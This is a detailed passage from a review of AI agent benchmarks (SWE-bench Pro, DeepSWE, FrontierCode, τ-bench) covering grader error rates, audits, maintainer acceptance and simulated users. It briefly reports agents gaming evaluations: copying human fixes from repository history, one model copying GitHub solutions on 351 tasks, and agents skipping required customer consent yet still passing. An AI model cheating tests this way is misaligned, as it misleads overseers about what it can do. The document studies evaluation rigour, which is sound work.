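To compare the graders, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. Datacurve reported 8.5% false positives and 24% false negatives for SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

VentureBeat reported that SWE-bench Pro "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time". The 24% is probably a share of all verdicts, though the wording suggests a share of the correct solutions. *When the Ruler Is Wrong* puts the total disagreement between tests and judge at 33% for SWE-bench Pro and 1.4% for DeepSWE, and each total is the sum of that benchmark's two error figures. For SWE-bench Pro, these are 24% for correct solutions that failed and 8.5% for wrong ones that passed. If the 24% were a share of the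 correct solutions and the 8.5% a share of the wrong ones, the total would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%. On that reading, out of 1,000 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, about 240 were correct and failed, and about 85 were wrong and passed.

These results depend on the judge's verdicts, which nobody checked against a set of known answers, so a disagreement may be the judge's mistake. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to share the same fault. If they always did, 30 tasks would give the 24% a standard error of about 8 points. The comparison also favors DeepSWE, because Datacurve had already corrected its tests using model-assisted reviews of agents' attempts. Even so, the difference between 33% and 1.4% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

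#### Criticism of DeepSWE

Datacurve builds training data for AI developers, and a benchmark that exposes weaknesses in leading models is good advertising for its business. Some commenters suspected that the company meant to sell developers the data they would need to raise their scores. Datacurve did publish its tasks and the records behind its audit, so others can check them. But future models may train on the published tasks, which would weaken the benchmark's protection against contamination.

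The simplest check of a coding benchmark is to run each task's reference solution through that task's tests. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) did this for under a dollar a few days after the benchmark's launch. All 113 reference solutions failed at first because Kim's computer lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause may be faulty tasks, unreliable tests or a change in the environment. SWE-bench's automatic filter would have dropped such tasks.

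Kim also criticised Datacurve's claim that its minimal harness puts no model at a disadvantage. The evidence was a single run on ten tasks with three models, far too little to rule out an effect of several points. Shi concedes that the pilot was small and that the benchmark underrepresents finding bugs and reorganising existing code, which take up much of developers' time. An updated version of the benchmark removed the repositories' later history. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, it also grades each patch in a fresh environment.

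### How grading errors change a score

Suppose a model solves a share t of the tasks correctly. The grader rejects some of its correct solutions (the false-negative rate, FN) and accepts some of its wrong ones (the false-positive rate, FP). The score that people see is then

observed score = t × (1 − FN) + (1 − t) × FP

Suppose the model correctly solves 60% of tasks, and the grader rejects 20% of correct solutions (false negatives) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (false positives). The grader then passes correct solutions on 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of tasks and wrong ones on 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%, for an observed score of 52%. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so a score can be close to the true rate even though the grader is often wrong about individual attempts.

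Someone who knows both rates can turn the formula round:

t = (observed score − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

Here that gives (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.60. The formula takes the false-negative rate as a share of correct solutions and the false-positive rate as a share of wrong ones, so Datacurve's figures cannot be used in it directly. If, for example, 500 of 1,000 attempts passed, 415 of those would be correct and 85 wrong. Another 240 correct attempts would have failed, making 655 correct solutions and 345 wrong ones. The false-negative rate would then be 240/655, or 37%, and the false-positive rate 85/345, or 25%, both much higher than the published figures.

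The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates for every model. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the tasks, and the false-positive rate is 10% for both. One writes code much like the original developers', so the tests reject only 10% of its correct solutions, and it scores 58%. The other uses different designs, so the tests reject 30% of its correct solutions, and it scores 46%. Correcting both scores with the average false-negative rate of 20% gives 69% and 51%, which widens the gap between two equally good models from 12 points to 17.

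Such differences are likely in practice, because a model that remembers or copies the original solution will rarely fail a strict test. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found signs of this on SWE-bench Verified when they loosened tests that seemed too strict and regraded old patches. Among the 30 best submissions, one gained 33 tasks and another 60, and 28 of the 30 changed rank. These gains are upper limits, since loosened tests can also accept wrong patches. Fixing the tests and regrading everything is safer than adjusting the scores with a formula.

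### What automated audits find and miss

Models are now good enough to do much of this checking. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the instructions, reference programs, graders and environments of tasks in two scientific benchmarks. In one benchmark, the models found 12 faults that its authors then confirmed, including an instruction that named a data file the reference program did not use. In the other, experts had already corrected 24 faults in a set of 50 tasks. The best single model found 13 of the 24, and the five together found 20. All five also found that one reference program silently dropped two samples, which the experts had missed.

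The audit of the 50 tasks cost less than $15, but someone had to sort through its 383 findings, many of which were duplicates or of doubtful importance. The broader audit by Wang and colleagues also had limits. It found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. When people checked 56 of its most serious findings across several benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73%.

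Aggarwal and Hu looked for only one fault, tests that reject a reasonable solution. Two models reviewed each task's instruction and tests, and a task counted as faulty only if both flagged it. Together they caught 89% of the tasks known to be faulty and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be sound. On SWE-bench Pro they caught only 78% of the faulty tasks, perhaps because its long requirements make more of the tests' checks look justified. They flagged 23% of all tasks in Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

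The 35% is for this fault alone, while OpenAI's 30% covers all four categories. But Aggarwal and Hu set a lower bar, counting any test that would reject at least one reasonable solution, even if most developers would write something that passes. The known answers were also clear cases, so the error rates for borderline tasks may be higher. When they loosened the flagged tests in Verified, 61% of the failed patches passed. When they loosened tests that neither model had flagged, 29% passed, and most of the ones they inspected were wrong, so some of the 61% must be wrong too.

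High detection rates can be misleading because an auditor can flag a faulty task for a reason unrelated to the real fault. Aggarwal and Hu cite Park (2026), who found that counting such cases as successes overstates detection by up to 54 percentage points.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) requires stronger proof. Its auditing agents had to write an alternative fix and show that the tests reject it. They examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents, and concluded that the tests of 1,091 reject correct work. Two families of models agreed on 963 of these. Running the code proves that the tests reject the alternative fix, but the judgment that the fix is correct still depends on how the models interpret the instruction.

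Some faults don't show up in a task's text. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found agents in SWE-bench Verified copying the human fix from the repository's history, which an auditor can see only by reading what the agents did. To repair SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI and Reflection AI examined both the tasks and agents' attempts at them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first audit, in which an agent compared instructions with tests and solutions, led to flags on 161 tasks. A second audit, which examined the failures of strong agents, flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. One task's instruction led capable agents to list a Mac program as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", and the mismatch was discovered because those agents failed.

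Engineers then reviewed every flag and rejected the flags on 45 tasks. More than half of the rejected flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution. A final review of the whole set added missing requirements to 94 tasks, most of which neither audit had flagged. OpenAI was therefore probably too generous in treating its unflagged tasks as sound.

### The repaired SWE-bench Pro

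Version 2, released in October 2026, keeps 642 of the 731 public tasks. The team removed 89 tasks and repaired 391, so it changed or dropped 66% of the original set. That figure overstates the share of broken tasks, because about half of the changes concerned only the grading software or the environment, and some of those just made the grader run fewer irrelevant tests. Faults in the instructions or tests were the main reason for changes to 212 tasks, or 29% of the original set, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

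When an instruction left something out, the team added it and kept the test. If the test was at fault, the team usually dropped the task. When an engineer corrected an instruction after an audit, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or solution had to pass the hidden tests by following the new text. The grader runs in a fresh environment, and agents can no longer reach the internet during an attempt. In an earlier round of the repair, one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the team blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

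Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, all but four, and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%. Smaller, cheaper models score lower, down to 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. On 51 tasks the team chose because several families of models had failed them, Opus 5 scores 98% and Haiku 5.5 scores 53%. The benchmark can therefore help a buyer choose among cheaper models, but it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

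The high scores are good evidence that leading agents can carry out a well-specified change across several files. They are weaker evidence that agents can handle vague requests, since many of the repairs made the instructions more explicit. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired instructions. Of these, 18 belonged to tasks that every tested system had previously failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The code and its fixes are also older than the models, so a model may have learned them in training, and cutting off its internet access would not remove that knowledge.

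## FrontierCode and whether maintainers would accept the code

Hidden tests check what a program does. A maintainer who reviews a pull request also has to maintain the code afterwards, so they may send back a change even if it works. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would reject AI-written patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Three months later, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark whose grader includes maintainers' requirements.

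### Maintainers review patches that passed

METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for testing Python code. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 issues. Epoch AI had generated the patches by running five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its own harness. For each patch, a maintainer accepted it or requested revisions, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

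The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them where any patch came from. Their projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Most of the rejected patches probably needed only finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change.

METR therefore reported each model's result as a percentage of the human result. If maintainers accept a model's work on 34% of the tasks, its normalised score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment, since every human patch passes the tests.

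On average, the normalised acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which normalisation raises to 33%. METR also estimated time horizons, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. Both estimates are rough because few tasks in Verified take long.

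Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests even though they did not fix the issue or broke something else. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 produced working patches with poor code in many cases where earlier models would have failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Anthropic models.

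### How well the result holds up

The agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request before a maintainer merges it. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. But small complaints do not explain the whole gap, because the models' scores were still only about half their automated scores when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% complete.

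The reviews differed from real ones in other ways. The maintainers could not run the automated checks they normally rely on, although they knew that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR deleted stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But a maintainer might have recognised a human patch as code already in the project, which would have raised the human baseline and exaggerated the gap.

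The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its standard error is about 7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81%, and the gap from about 16 to 30 points. METR's published error estimate does not include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may reflect that one person's strictness.

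METR made a bigger assumption when it counted patches that failed the tests as ones maintainers would reject. Maintainers checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. By contrast, OpenAI's audit of Verified found tests that could reject correct work in more than half of the 138 tasks it examined.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups chose their samples. OpenAI picked tasks that its model o3 struggled with, and METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so neither sample was random. The groups also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, which may be wrong even when the tests are unfair. A patch that works but is badly written would count as a false negative for OpenAI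 but not for METR.

With one case in 27, the true rate could be as high as 19% even if the sample had been random. At that rate, maintainers would have accepted another 8% of all attempts, or 12% after normalisation, and the gap would shrink to about 12 points. So the tests probably overstated how much of the agents' work was ready to merge, but by how much is far less certain than the standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

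METR also found that acceptance improved more slowly than the automated scores, by 9.6 points a year. This is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than the automated scores.

The levels are also out of date, since the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025 and the best models now pass about 97% of Verified. At the time, METR thought the gap made it slightly less surprising that AI tools had slowed down experienced developers in its 2025 trial.

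### How FrontierCode grades a patch

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's experiments as one reason for building a different kind of grader. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to work out from the code what the maintainer would want. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

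Hidden tests check how the program behaves, and ordinary commands check that it builds and meets the formatting rules. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail because the fault is still there. Scope checks limit which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model reviews the patch for readability and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

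Another language model handles tests that are too narrow. If the agent has given a function a different name from the one in the reference solution, this model edits the tests or the program so that they work together, and then the tests run as usual. This could allow a correct patch to pass on the pylint task in Verified, where the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The editing could also hide a real fault or introduce one, and Lu and colleagues give no error rate for this step.

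Maintainers class each criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the patch, and as a non-blocker otherwise. A patch passes if it meets all the blockers. Its score is then the weighted share of all criteria that it meets, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. If an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks and earns 80% of the available weight on those 50, its pass rate is 50% and its score is 40%.

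One task concerns a C++ program that checks data files. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that sends warnings to the error stream, and then use it for every warning in the program. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each warning. The task's author had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

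The objection is reasonable, but a maintainer could explain it in a sentence and the agent could probably fix the code in a minute. FrontierCode does not let the agent revise its code after feedback, so the score measures first drafts, as METR's results do. The benchmark also turns one maintainer's judgement into a fixed rule. Such judgements seem to vary a good deal, since METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had merged.

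Cognition tried to catch bad criteria before release. Each author had to attempt to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, write a valid solution that differed from the reference, and produce four solutions whose scores ranged from 0 to 100%. Cognition also used Devin to look for further ways to cheat, and one of the company's researchers reviewed every task. These checks should remove many loopholes, but they do not show that a second maintainer of the same project would make the same decisions. To find out, Cognition could ask maintainers who did not write the criteria to review a sample of patches without seeing the scores. Lu and colleagues report neither such a check nor a score for human developers.

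### From 13.4% to 49.1% in five months

The first release had three sets of tasks: Diamond, the 50 hardest; Main, the 100 hardest; and Extended, all 150. Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three, with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main, and 51.8% on Extended. GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3%. Lu and colleagues do not explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they used the models' own results, the Diamond scores are low partly because they chose tasks that the models had failed.

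Version 1.1 kept the Main and Extended sets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it gives zero to attempts in which the agent appears to have looked up a solution online, but allows other uses of the internet. In July, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) listed Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on the new Main set, 12 points above its score on the old one. The revision may have made the benchmark easier, but the increase may also come from a different metric, because the table is headed "pass rate" and a pass rate is never lower than the corresponding score.

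The changes in version 2.0 were larger. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the tasks come from 55% more repositories and include security patches and performance work. Compared with 1.1, the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines. There are also 43% more blockers. Cognition ran eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
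|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1% on version 2.0. This score isn't directly comparable with the 13.4% from June, which covers the 50 hardest tasks of an old set, because version 2.0 uses different tasks and stricter criteria. The almost fourfold difference therefore doesn't measure how much AI improved at writing mergeable code in those five months. The eight models' results show that the choice of version alone can move a score by 9 to 27 points, so no single correction would put the two figures on one scale. Results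 on the same version can also come from different harnesses, and Epoch AI lists results from Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin.

Version 2.0 separates the models better than version 1.1, which makes it more useful for choosing between them. The best and worst of the eight models are 28 points apart on version 2.0, compared with 11 on version 1.1.

### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode's false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Later in the same announcement, they say the 81% covers both false positives and false negatives, and they compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks" instead. Both statements are unlikely to be true. The figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts, but Lu and colleagues do not describe how they decided which attempts were correct.

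A low false-positive rate is also easier to achieve on a hard benchmark. If the rate is a share of all attempts, as Datacurve's figures for SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE seem to be, a benchmark that passes 10% of attempts cannot have more than 10% false positives, however bad its grader is. With so many blockers, the grader is more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work, and a separate false-negative rate would show how often it does so. The comparison also predates the October repair of SWE-bench Pro.

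Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Cognition keeps the tasks private, although it offers to evaluate any developer's model. Keeping the tasks private also keeps the criteria out of training data, which is an advantage over DeepSWE. Models may still have seen some of the solutions, because the projects are public and the reference solution is the same as the code in the project's own pull request in 40% of the original tasks and 20% of those in version 2.0.

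Secrecy is a bigger drawback here than it would be for an ordinary set of hidden tests, because Cognition deliberately grades agents on things that the prompt does not mention. If a prompt describes a bug in one function and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both, as a careful developer would. But OpenAI counted tests for unmentioned features as faults in Verified, and whether an agent can fairly be expected to infer a hidden requirement depends on the details of the task. The standard may also be stricter than that of a real review. Cognition often found subtle errors in code that came from the projects, and the reference solutions now differ from the original pull requests in 80% of the tasks.

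Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it trains its own coding models. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes one of them with its score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. Six weeks later, the same model scored 23.9% on version 2.0 and fell from third to sixth place among the eight models. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose score fell about as far. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the gains from the extra training carried over to the new tasks. This suggests that SWE-2's drop was not caused by Cognition fitting it to the older version. Cognition also published the lower score itself.

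Cognition also depends on some of the developers it ranks. Its product notice, *Claude Fable 5 available in Devin* (2026), mentions that the Anthropic model earned the top FrontierCode score. In *Working at the frontier* (2026), an Anthropic customer story, Silas Alberti, one of the benchmark's authors, calls Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. There is no sign that this affected the scores, but readers have to take more on trust than with a public benchmark.

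### Work that coding benchmarks leave out

In their November 2026 study of coding benchmarks, Berndt and colleagues also checked what ability each benchmark's makers say it measures. Of the eight benchmarks they could analyse, only the papers for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual stated the intended ability explicitly. One of the researchers inferred it for the other six, with help from a language model. For FrontierCode, the researcher inferred "coding capability", meaning the ability to write code that a reviewer would merge. Berndt and colleagues argue that readers cannot judge whether a benchmark's tasks cover the intended ability if its makers don't specify it.

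They consider rubrics like FrontierCode's a good starting point for measuring code quality, but note that researchers still have to show that a language model's verdicts accurately reflect that quality. Their study is preliminary and does not show that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

Some benchmarks test more than changing a program to match a request. SWE-Atlas has 124 questions about existing code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks, which involve reorganising code without changing what it does. In Vibe Code Bench, the agent builds a whole web application from a written specification, and a second agent tests it in a browser. Even so, Berndt and colleagues caution against treating the scores as measures of software engineering as a whole, which also includes requirements, architecture, code review and maintenance.

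They would also like benchmarks to show what happens to a codebase after agents have worked on it for a long time. METR's maintainers and FrontierCode's graders both judged one patch at a time. Many small changes that are each good enough to merge can together make a program harder to work on, for instance if each adds its own version of a function they could have shared.

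## τ-bench and customer service with simulated users

A coding agent usually gets all its instructions at the start, but an agent that handles returns or changes flights has to find out what the customer wants, check whether the company's rules allow it, and sometimes refuse. τ-bench tests this with a simulated user. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for other businesses, released the benchmark in June 2024.

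### A flight change that the policy forbids

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for a fictional airline and a fictional retailer, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the retailer's holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. The simulated user, originally GPT-4, follows a scenario that the agent never sees.

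In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change the flight, she wants to cancel and rebook. The agent looks up her reservation and finds a basic economy ticket bought 21 hours earlier. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets but lets customers cancel them within 24 hours of booking. The agent therefore refuses the change and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The customer tells it to cancel, and it calls the cancellation tool.

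When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one that the reference actions would have produced. The agent's wording and the number of questions it asks don't affect the grade. An agent that gave in to the customer and changed the ticket would fail, even if the customer was pleased.

Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something. In one, a shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The policy also requires the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before it changes anything, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent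 could skip this step and still pass.

This kind of grading works only if each scenario has a single correct outcome. If a scenario doesn't specify which card to use, the simulated user may pick a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task, inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved, and rewrote ambiguous scenarios.

GPT-4o had the highest scores in 2024, with 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its instructions, its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, so common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it could solve. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, which makes the airline tasks the better test of following written rules.

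### Succeeding every time

A company that serves thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task.

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes. The share of all-success choices is an unbiased estimate of the chance that k new attempts would all succeed:

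pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k), averaged over the tasks

With 6 successes in 8 attempts and k = 4, this is C(6,4)/C(8,4) = 15/70, or 21%. Raising the success rate to the fourth power gives 0.75⁴, or 32%, but that estimate is too high on average.

Coding researchers often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k), averaged over the tasks

In the same example it is 100%, because an agent that failed only twice must have succeeded at least once in any four of its attempts. That measure makes sense if hidden tests can pick out the working program, but a customer whose flight the agent wrongly cancelled isn't helped by three other attempts that would have gone well.

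The leaderboard in the *τ-bench* code repository gives airline results for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column shows what the results would be if every task had the same 46% chance of success and the attempts were independent.

| Attempts that must all succeed | Recorded pass^k | Equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 32.6% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 26.3% | 9.7% |
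| 4 | 22.5% | 4.5% |

The recorded figures fall much more slowly, so the failures must cluster on certain tasks. The first two rows can be used to estimate roughly how much the tasks differ. The variance of the success rate across tasks is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or 0.326 − 0.46² = 0.114, which makes the standard deviation about 34 percentage points. The agent could do some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. But the agent will also be marked as failing almost every time on a task with a wrong reference answer, so the clustering may not reflect how hard the tasks are for the agent.

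### Customers who have to do something themselves

In the original benchmark, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have to carry out part of the repair. The simulated customer has tools for a simulated phone that the agent can't use, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off.

In one task, a customer's phone shows "No Service". The agent asks him to check the phone's status, and he reports that airplane mode is on. He turns it off, but there is still no signal. The agent asks about the SIM card, which the phone doesn't recognise, and tells him to take it out and put it back in, which restores the connection. The grader checks only that the phone is connected at the end, so the agent can fix the two faults in either order.

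Barres and colleagues generated these tasks by combining small faults, each with a known repair. A program checks that the problem persists until the last repair is made and is then solved. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. To see how much of the difficulty came from working through a customer, Barres and colleagues also let the agent operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to work through the customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the customer, because the agent that worked alone also got a written summary of the problem and of what counted as solved.

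Models have since come to solve nearly all of the phone tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of test results, marks the benchmark as saturated.

In March 2026, Sierra released a third version, *τ³-Bench*, with two harder settings. One is a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, some of which mention tools that the agent would not otherwise know about. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. It still solved only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so finding them was not its only problem.

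The other new setting is a phone call with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents solved 26 to 38% of the tasks under these conditions and 31 to 51% with clean audio. Text models solved about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. Many calls went wrong at the start, when the agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't identify the customer. According to Barres, voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't use extended reasoning by May.

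### Credit for doing nothing, and wrong answer keys

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that sends empty replies and never touches the database passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In many airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. GPT-4o scored lower than the empty agent on the airline tasks, at 35.2%. Because the empty agent behaves the same way every time, its pass^4 is also 38%, compared with 22.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

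These tasks still test whether an agent that talks to the customer can be persuaded to break a rule, which the grader will usually catch. GPT-4o scored only 10.8% without the policy, far below the do-nothing agent, presumably because it did much of what customers asked. Failing such a task is therefore decent evidence that the agent did something it shouldn't have, but passing doesn't show that it knew the rule. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers report the score of a do-nothing agent, which would have made the problem obvious.

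Other airline tasks have wrong reference answers. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, from Princeton HAL, a university project that runs agents on existing benchmarks, counts 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others include cancellations that the policy forbids, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. In a few tasks, the requested action is impossible because the date has already passed.

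The project now also reports results for the 26 remaining tasks. In Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the top three agents score 83.1%, 80.8% and 78.5%. With only 26 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, so these differences are too small to show which of the three is best.

Amazon did part of the correction work. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed attempts step by step. Each additional wrong step that changed the database reduced the odds of success by up to 92% in airline tasks and 96% in retail tasks. This result follows partly from the grading method, which compares final databases. Sierra included fixes from Amazon and Anthropic in the third version, which corrected wrong reference actions and ambiguous instructions in all three older settings.

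An agent can also fail a task by finding a legitimate solution that the task's author missed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this happened to Claude Opus 4.5 on an airline task. The customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, and the reference answer was to refuse. The model instead upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin and then changed the flight, which the written policy allowed, though an airline might not like it. The grader accepts only one final database state, so it rejected this solution even though the customer got the change they wanted.

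The harness caused problems too. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* reports that the project withdrew all results from one harness in December 2025, after finding that the harness's worked examples included test tasks. The remaining leaderboard lists o4-mini at high effort twice, at 56% and 18%, a gap that probably comes from the harness.

### Simulated customers compared with real people

Simulated users also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer and note where it departed from its instructions. They found errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the phone ones. Most were harmless, but an error made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of phone conversations. If such errors occurred at random in 13% of airline conversations, even a perfect agent would have a pass^4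 of only 0.87⁴, or 57%. The phone simulator did better because its tools limited what it could do and report. Its 6% is a rough estimate from 3 of 50 conversations, and today's scores of 99% suggest that such errors are now rarer or that agents can recover from them.

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave like a real customer. Two studies therefore had people play the customers in τ-bench. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States, who together went through all 165 tasks three times with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, but their participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

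The people wrote shorter and less polite messages than the simulators. When the agent asked one participant for his name, ZIP code and order number, he typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 29% of the people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and about 15% contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 49%. Simulators also complained less when the agent made a mistake and more readily suggested alternatives.

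The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. This 14-point gap is the largest among many simulators, so it overstates the typical difference, but Zhou and colleagues are probably right that cooperative customers make the tasks easier.

Some of the gap may come from asking people to follow a script. If a participant forgets the second of two scripted requests, the agent fails because the grader requires both. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Real customers can be vague and change their minds, but they don't have to remember requests that someone else wrote for them. The success rate with recruited participants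 therefore isn't necessarily the rate a company would see.

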